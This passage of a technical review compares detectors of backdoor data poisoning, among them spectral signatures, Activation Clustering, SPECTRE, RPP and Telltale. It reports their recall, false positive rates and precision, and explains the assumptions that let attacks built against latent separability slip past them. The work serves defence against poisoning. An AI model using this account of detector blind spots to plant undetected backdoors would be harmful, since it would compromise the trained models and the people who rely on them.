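| Dataset | Poison share | Ceiling | Measured AUROC | Implied AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
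| X-rays | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| X-rays | 16% | 0.941 | 0.940 | 1.00 |
| X-rays | 28% | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.851 | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.778 | 0.545 | 0.58 |

On the X-rays, the spectral score separated the poison almost perfectly at every share, and nearly all of the apparent decline comes from the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the score did slightly worse at the two lower shares. Only the last result is far below the highest value possible for it, as expected if the two groups were tied.

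In one X-ray run at a 5% poisoning rate, clustering found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm. Tamang also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. The class had 1,449 images, so this rule could flag at most 145. The 145 images with the highest spectral scores were all poisoned, so the rule found 61.7% of the poisoned images and missed the other 90 because of the cutoff.

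The ceiling also explains most of the benefit of combining the detectors. A clustering flag adds 0.5 to an image's combined score, which lifts poisoned images above high-ranking clean images in other classes. Clustering alone could do as much. If ties count as half, a flag with 99.5% recall and no false positives has an AUROC of 0.998, slightly above the combined score's 0.996 on the X-rays at a 10% rate.

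*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) reports an even lower average AUROC of 0.64 for spectral signatures, over 14 combinations of dataset and attack with 5% of the data poisoned. It attributes the low score to the detector not knowing the target class. A detector can therefore have a low AUROC over a whole dataset even if it separates poisoned from clean examples well within the target class, but that separation is of little use to a defender who cannot identify the class.

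### Classes of unequal size

Real datasets rarely have equal classes, so the poison share also depends on which class the attacker chooses. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept one CIFAR-10 class at full size and reduced the other nine. In the most extreme version, the large class had 5,000 images and each of the others had 25. They used a poisoning rate of 0.3% in several tests, which would be about 16 images in this version. Those images would make up 0.3% of the large class if they carried its label, but 39% of a small class if they carried that label instead. In the original balanced dataset, the same rate gives a share of 2.9%.

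Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker relabels images from small classes as the largest class. This makes the attack easier, because a network trained on imbalanced data already tends to predict the largest class. On MNIST with extreme imbalance, 18 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 95%.

It also makes detection harder. The next table gives results for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, including RPP (randomized probability perturbation), the detector Lin and colleagues propose.

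| Largest class relative to smallest | Spectral signatures, recall | Activation Clustering, recall | RPP, recall | RPP, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 93.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 times | 55.6% | 56.1% | 96.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 times | 35.2% | 50.8% | 96.7% | 3.2% |
| 100 times | 29.7% | 39.2% | 100% | 9.2% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0% | 83.3% | 14.3% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the largest class dominating the statistics and to small classes having too few examples for reliable estimates. The share formula suggests that a simpler cause may also contribute. As the other classes shrink, q grows, so poison at a fixed dataset rate becomes a smaller share of the large class. That share may then be too small to produce a cluster or a top direction.

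### How RPP scores one image at a time

RPP does not use clusters or hidden features. It relies on the observation that a trigger usually keeps working when someone adds random noise to the image, while the evidence for an ordinary classification is easier to disturb. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then, for each image:

1. records the network's probability for every class;
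2. adds random noise to the image three times and records the probabilities again;
3. takes the largest change in any class's probability for each noisy copy, and averages the three.

A low score is suspicious. Suppose the network gives an ordinary speed-limit sign a 90% probability of being "speed limit", and noise lowers it to 60%, 80% and 50%. If no other class changes by more, the score is the average of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, or about 0.27. For a stickered stop sign, the probability of "speed limit" might go from 99% to 98%, 99% and 97%, which gives a score of 0.01.

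The defender sets the threshold using a small set of trusted images, 100 in the main experiments. For a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score among the trusted images, and the defender flags every image in the dataset that scores at or below it.

### What the guarantees cover

RPP's first guarantee limits false positives. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the 100 trusted ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order, so it has a 6/101 (5.9%) chance of being among the six lowest. Lin and colleagues state the limit as 6.0%. The limit holds on average over possible sets of trusted images, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

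With 100 trusted images, the false positive rate on held-out clean images was between 4.0% and 5.5%. (Lin and colleagues describe these figures as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but chance alone should put that percentile near 10%, so they may be averages.) In the main tests on balanced CIFAR-10, however, the rate exceeded 6.0% for seven of ten attacks and reached 19.6%. This may be because the network had trained on the images being checked but not on the trusted ones. Clean images that the network had already fitted may change less under noise, which would break the assumption behind the guarantee.

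The second guarantee concerns detection. Let L be the length of the trigger, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Let p be the probability that the network gives the target class on the triggered image, and r an upper limit on the chance that it assigns a noisy copy without the trigger to that class. The theorem promises detection if

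L ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(r))

Here ζ is an upper bound on the image's score, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold for ζ. The theorem assumes that noise always lowers the target class's probability on a triggered image. This held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images they checked.

However, the published proof appears to establish the reverse implication. It shows that a triggered image's score is at least p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) + L/σ), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.99, r = 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10. The formula then requires a trigger length of at least about 2.9 for detection. A trigger of length 2 gives a score of at least 0.35, so RPP must miss it. With a length of 4, the lower limit drops to zero, but the score could still be above the threshold. The proof therefore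 shows that detection requires a long enough trigger, but not that a long enough trigger guarantees detection. In any case, the defender could not check the condition without knowing the trigger.

The evidence for RPP is experimental. Across ten kinds of attack on balanced CIFAR-10, its recall was between 89.0% and 98.8%. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, recall fell to between 41.5% and 83.3%, with false positive rates of 3.8% to 23.3%. Activation Clustering found at most 0.6% of the poison in those tests, and spectral signatures found at most 14.7%.

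RPP gets worse with extreme imbalance because predictions for clean images become stable too. The network assigns almost every image to the largest class with great confidence, so noise rarely changes the prediction. Lin and colleagues report that the threshold dropped from around 0.5 on balanced data to about 0.001 at the most extreme imbalance.

When there is so little poison, even a modest false positive rate can discard far more clean images than poisoned ones. At a 0.3% poison rate, 83.3% recall and a 14.3% false positive rate would mean removing about 13 of 16 poisoned images along with some 740 clean ones. Results were similar on ten classes from iNaturalist, a wildlife photograph collection whose classes naturally vary in size. Across six attacks, RPP found between 74.8% and 87.1% of the poison and wrongly flagged between 10.9% and 24.3% of the clean images.

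## How the methods compare on the same attacks

Most results so far come from teams that tested their own detectors on attacks they chose. Qi and colleagues instead ran spectral signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE on the same poisoned data. They published the results at ICLR 2023, so the comparison leaves out newer detectors.

### Six attacks with 150 poisoned images

Each attack used 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which is 0.3% of the dataset and about 3% of the target class. The table gives the fraction of these images that each method removed, averaged over three training runs.

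| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Overlaid picture | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Faint pattern, different in each image | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Visible pattern, different in each image | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Source-specific patch | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |

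SPECTRE did best by a wide margin. It found all of the source-specific poison even with only 50 poisoned images. But SPECTRE and spectral signatures were both given the true number of poisoned images. The network also had only 64 features, which made it easier for SPECTRE to estimate their covariance. For every method, Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without random changes to the images and reported the better result, so the figures are upper limits.

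Five of the averages for Activation Clustering and SCAn are close to one third or two thirds, probably because the method found nearly all the poison in one or two of the three runs and almost none in the others. This is an inference, since the published results contain only averages, but the attack success rates after retraining support it. Without a defence, the clean-label attack succeeded 93.6% of the time. If Activation Clustering had stopped it completely in one run and had no effect in the other two, the average would be 62.4%, close to the published 62.2%. A defender who trains a single network may therefore get either a nearly clean dataset or an intact backdoor.

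The features carried a signal even where Activation Clustering failed. Qi and colleagues computed the silhouette score of the true split between poisoned and clean images. It was between 0.26 and 0.47 for all six attacks, and 0.39 for the faint pattern, where Activation Clustering found nothing. The failures more likely came from the small share of poisoned images. By the earlier rough calculation for k-means, a group that makes up 3% of a class must be nearly eight standard deviations away before a two-way split isolates it.

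When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 300, Activation Clustering's recall rose from 0% to 85% for the overlaid picture and from 31% to 96% for the visible varying pattern. But it still found none of the faint patterns, and spectral signatures found only 19% of them, down from 63.5%. SCAn found at least 94.7% of the poison in all five attacks they repeated with 300 images.

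Similar removal rates could also lead to very different attack success rates. Spectral signatures left about 55 poisoned images in the dataset for the faint pattern and about 56 for the source-specific patch. After retraining, the faint-pattern attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the source-specific patch attack 96.4%.

### What a flag is worth

A detector's precision, the fraction of flagged images that are poisoned, depends on how rare the poison is:

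precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the poisoned fraction of the dataset, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. When p is 0.3%, there are 332 clean images for every poisoned one, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. The next table applies this formula to the patch attack, which all four methods detected almost perfectly.

| Method | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
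|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 147 | about 2,100 | 7% |
| Activation Clustering | 150 | about 3,500 | 4% |
| SCAn | 149 | about 1,700 | 8% |
| SPECTRE | 150 | 75 | 67% |

The difference in precision between spectral signatures and SPECTRE comes almost entirely from how many images each removes. SPECTRE removes 225 images in total, which limits its precision to at most 67%. Spectral signatures removes 225 from each of the ten classes, so its precision cannot exceed 6.7% even if the poisoned images have the highest scores in their class.

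A figure of 7% may be good enough for someone who only wants a clean training set, since accuracy on ordinary photographs was 91.4% after spectral signatures removed 2,250 images, compared with 91.5% before. It is far too low for a company that wants to ban whoever supplied the flagged images.

If the dataset contains no poison, every flag is a false alarm. On clean CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 15% of the images and SPECTRE removed 1.5%, because each method removes a fixed quota, set here by assuming 500 poisoned images. Activation Clustering and SCAn removed almost nothing. The Activation Clustering result may not be typical, since Hou and colleagues found that it flagged 7.3% of a clean CIFAR-10 dataset.

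### Rankings that change with the data

Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison on GTSRB, a dataset of road signs, and on ten ImageNet classes, poisoning between 0.3% and 1% of the data. SPECTRE did not keep its lead on GTSRB.

| Dataset | Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Patch | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Overlaid picture | 70.9% | 84.8% | 0% | 0% |
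| GTSRB | Different in each image | 96.2% | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Source-specific patch | 97.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Patch | 70.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Overlaid noise | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On GTSRB, SPECTRE found all of the poison in one attack and none in the other three, possibly because it chose the wrong class to clean. Spectral signatures found the most poison overall, but it also discarded between 18% and 25% of the clean images, because it removes a quota of images from each of the 43 classes.

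SCAn's results on source-specific poison are especially inconsistent. Here it found all the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, the reverse of its results in Qi, Xie and colleagues' other comparison.

Khaddaj and colleagues also got very different results for SPECTRE, using its inventors' published code. They poisoned 750 images, or 1.5% of CIFAR-10, which should have been easier to detect than 150. In one dirty-label attack, the network retrained after SPECTRE classified 20.2% of triggered images correctly, compared with 19.9% without any defence. In another, it classified 45.3% correctly, compared with 49.6% without any defence. Activation Clustering made almost no difference in these two attacks either. The two teams used different networks and triggers, but it is not clear which difference matters.

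In the main CIFAR-10 tests, none of the four methods removed more than 13.3% of the poisoned samples when the attack was designed to defeat latent separability. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean samples when they used the true labels to find the boundary that best separated them, so some signal remained that the four detectors did not find.

### Activation Clustering beside newer detectors

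Hou and colleagues compared FLARE with Activation Clustering and four newer methods on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned. Two of the newer methods, SCALE-UP and MSPC, amplify an image's pixel values and check whether the network's prediction stays the same. IBD-PSC scales the network's weights instead. The fourth, CT, trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean images with random labels. These labels stop the network from learning ordinary content, so it fits mainly the poison.

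The table counts the attacks in which each method found at least 90% of the poison. Eight attacks had a single target class, and the other 14 were all-to-all or untargeted.

| Method | Single target, of 8 | All-to-all or untargeted, of 14 | Flagged in clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 6 | 0 | 7.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 7 | 0 | 31.4% |
| MSPC | 7 | 0 | 0.5% |
| IBD-PSC | 8 | 0 | 1.3% |
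| CT | 7 | 0 | 7.9% |
| FLARE | 8 | 13 | 0.01% |

On attacks with a single target class, Activation Clustering did nearly as well as methods published at least five years later. It found 99.5% of the patch poison in Hou and colleagues' tests. Tamang's version found none with about the same share of the data poisoned, because of its limit on cluster size, so Hou and colleagues must have used a different rule for choosing the poisoned cluster.

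Neither Activation Clustering nor CT found any of the clean-label poison, but the test was unusual because a clean-label attack on 10% of CIFAR-10 needs 5,000 images from the target class, which is the whole class. Activation Clustering would then have no clean images in that class to separate from the poison. The networks' accuracy fits this reading. It was about 84% with this attack, roughly ten percentage points lower than with the others, which is about the drop we would expect if the networks could no longer recognise one of the ten classes.

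### Following each example's loss through training

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, proposed a detector in 2025 that uses neither hidden features nor class labels. Their method, Telltale, tracks each example's loss from one training epoch to the next. Their reasoning is that the network learns the backdoor as a separate task, so the losses of poisoned examples should fluctuate differently. The defender:

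1. trains a network on the suspect data and records every example's loss after each epoch;
2. keeps only the epochs after the loss on separate validation data has levelled off;
3. compresses each sequence of losses with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise data and reconstruct it;
4. applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves;
5. runs DBSCAN and treats the examples outside the main cluster as poison.

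For each wave, the Fourier transform gives an amplitude (its size) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Suppose that over four epochs, one image has losses of (1, 3, 1, 3), a second has (1, 1, 3, 3), and a third has (3, 1, 1, 3). All three sequences have the same average and variance. The first is a wave that repeats every two epochs, and the other two are waves that repeat every four. The second and third have the same amplitudes and differ only in phase. Comparing amplitudes therefore groups images whose losses fluctuate at the same speed, even if their peaks come at different times.

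In Telltale, however, the transform comes after the compression. The compressed numbers need not follow the order of the epochs, so the waves the transform finds may not correspond to real fluctuations in the loss. The transform still seems to help. In a test with a patch trigger, recall was 99.9% and the false positive rate 0.17% with the transform, compared with 83.3% and 40.1% without it. Part of that difference may come from DBSCAN's radius, which might need adjusting when the input changes.

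Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with CT and with ASSET, which trains a network to have a low loss on clean examples and a high loss on poisoned ones. Unlike Telltale, CT and ASSET need some clean data. Each cell in the table gives recall followed by the false positive rate.

| CIFAR-10 test | ASSET | CT | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, 25 poisoned images | 90.7%, 1.5% | 12.0%, 8.3% | 95.5%, 0.6% |
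| Source-specific, 1,000 poisoned images | 73.4%, 37.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 97.6%, 0.5% |
| Designed against latent separability, 150 poisoned images | 65.3%, 24.6% | 93.5%, 4.9% | 95.3%, 2.0% |
| No poison | –, 37.0% | –, 6.6% | –, 1.2% |

Telltale did best in every row, but its precision depends heavily on the amount of poison. In the source-specific test, about 82% of the flagged images were poisoned. In the clean-label test, Telltale found about 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also flagged about 300 clean ones, a precision of about 7%.

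Telltale needs no class labels, so it also works on tasks without classes. In one test, a network estimated people's ages from photographs, and the poisoned images carried a white square and the label 50. Telltale found all the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the clean ones. On speech and text, its recall was between 94.7% and 99.4%. The paper's abstract gives 95.52% as the lowest recall and 0.61% as the highest false positive rate in all the tests, but the results include a lower recall and a higher false positive rate.

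DBSCAN matters most when the data is clean. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means, the method flagged 51% of a clean dataset. With hierarchical clustering set to two clusters, it flagged 43%.

The clean images that Telltale flags tend to be difficult to classify. In two of the tests, the trained network misclassified about 59% of them. Many may have been mislabelled or unclear, but some could be rare images with correct labels.

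Gao and colleagues relied on earlier papers in which ASSET and CT had outperformed the four classic methods, rather than rerunning those methods themselves. This is weak evidence because the rankings change so much between tests. Hou and colleagues also point out that Telltale's tests left out all-to-all and untargeted attacks, where CT and the other newer methods failed.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

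Khaddaj and colleagues' example of cats in hats shows why no detector can work against every possible trigger. Suppose an attacker's dataset contained exactly the same pictures as an innocent one in which some cats happen to wear hats. Any algorithm that sees only the data must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Methods from robust statistics usually avoid this problem by assuming something about the clean data, such as that it is roughly normally distributed, and treating points that don't fit as suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of what photographs look like, so a detector of poisoned images has to get its assumption from somewhere else.

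A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models predict "deer". In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for such triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315, with at least one in every model. One patch that covered 0.9% of the image made a network misclassify 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews turned 90% of a sentiment model's predictions negative.

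Tao and colleagues trace these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. But they found the triggers by searching trained models, so their results do not show that the responsible training examples would form a cluster or get high outlier scores.

Khaddaj and colleagues find that every existing defence relies on an assumption. Some rely on latent separability, and others on the incompatibility that Jin and colleagues use. Some depend on the trigger being small or faint, but a pasted hat is neither. Certified defences, which guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction, depend on the model being able to do well using only common features, which Khaddaj and colleagues consider unrealistic for real datasets.

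Latent separability can also fail without an attacker, because a clean class may look like two groups. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, some clean classes had higher silhouette scores than some poisoned ones, so a high score does not prove that a class is poisoned.

Detection may still be useful despite this argument. Many real attackers may use conspicuous patches that few natural features resemble, and a defender may not mind losing some unusual clean images. But good results on known attacks do not show that a detector will catch a trigger that violates the detector's assumption.

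### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any natural feature that occurs in the same number of training images. They define a feature as anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k of its training images have it. The output here is the score for the image's label minus the highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is

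s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the average output on images with a red square is 1.00 when the training data contains 100 such images and 1.03 when it contains 101. The strength at k = 100 is then 0.03. Adding one more image containing grass would usually change the output much less.

This assumption follows partly from the definition of a successful backdoor. Without poison, the model should not give triggered images the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g is high once all the poison is present. The strength must therefore be large at some k in between, but not necessarily at the k the defender examines.

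In one experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger's estimated strength at each image separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. They had trained each model on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The models had learned the trigger fully from these, so another poisoned image made no difference and the estimated strength was close to zero. The AUROC rose to 0.99 when they trained on 30% of the data instead, but a defender would not know in advance which fraction to use.

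To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the dataset and estimated how much including each training image changes the output on every other image. They searched for a group of images that strongly raise one another's outputs, as images with the same trigger should. They proved that the best such group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin relative to the errors in the estimates. Finding the best group takes too much computation to be practical, so they ran an approximate search from many random starting points and scored each image by how often it ended up in the chosen group.

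The final scores had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.96 across eight attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in one test, and retrained. The new networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of triggered images in every attack. Jin and colleagues' method was slightly better in six of the eight attacks but reached only 71% in one.

Removing 10% of the data keeps precision low, because when 1.5% of the images are poisoned, at most 15% of the removed images can be poison. Training 100,000 networks for each dataset also takes far more compute than most defenders have.

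The method would remove the same number of images from a clean dataset, starting with those that share the dataset's strongest natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make an even better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer flagging the planted one. That is reasonable if the only goal is to prevent attacks. But if the strongest feature were a tennis ball, the defender would delete the photographs that teach the model to recognise tennis balls.
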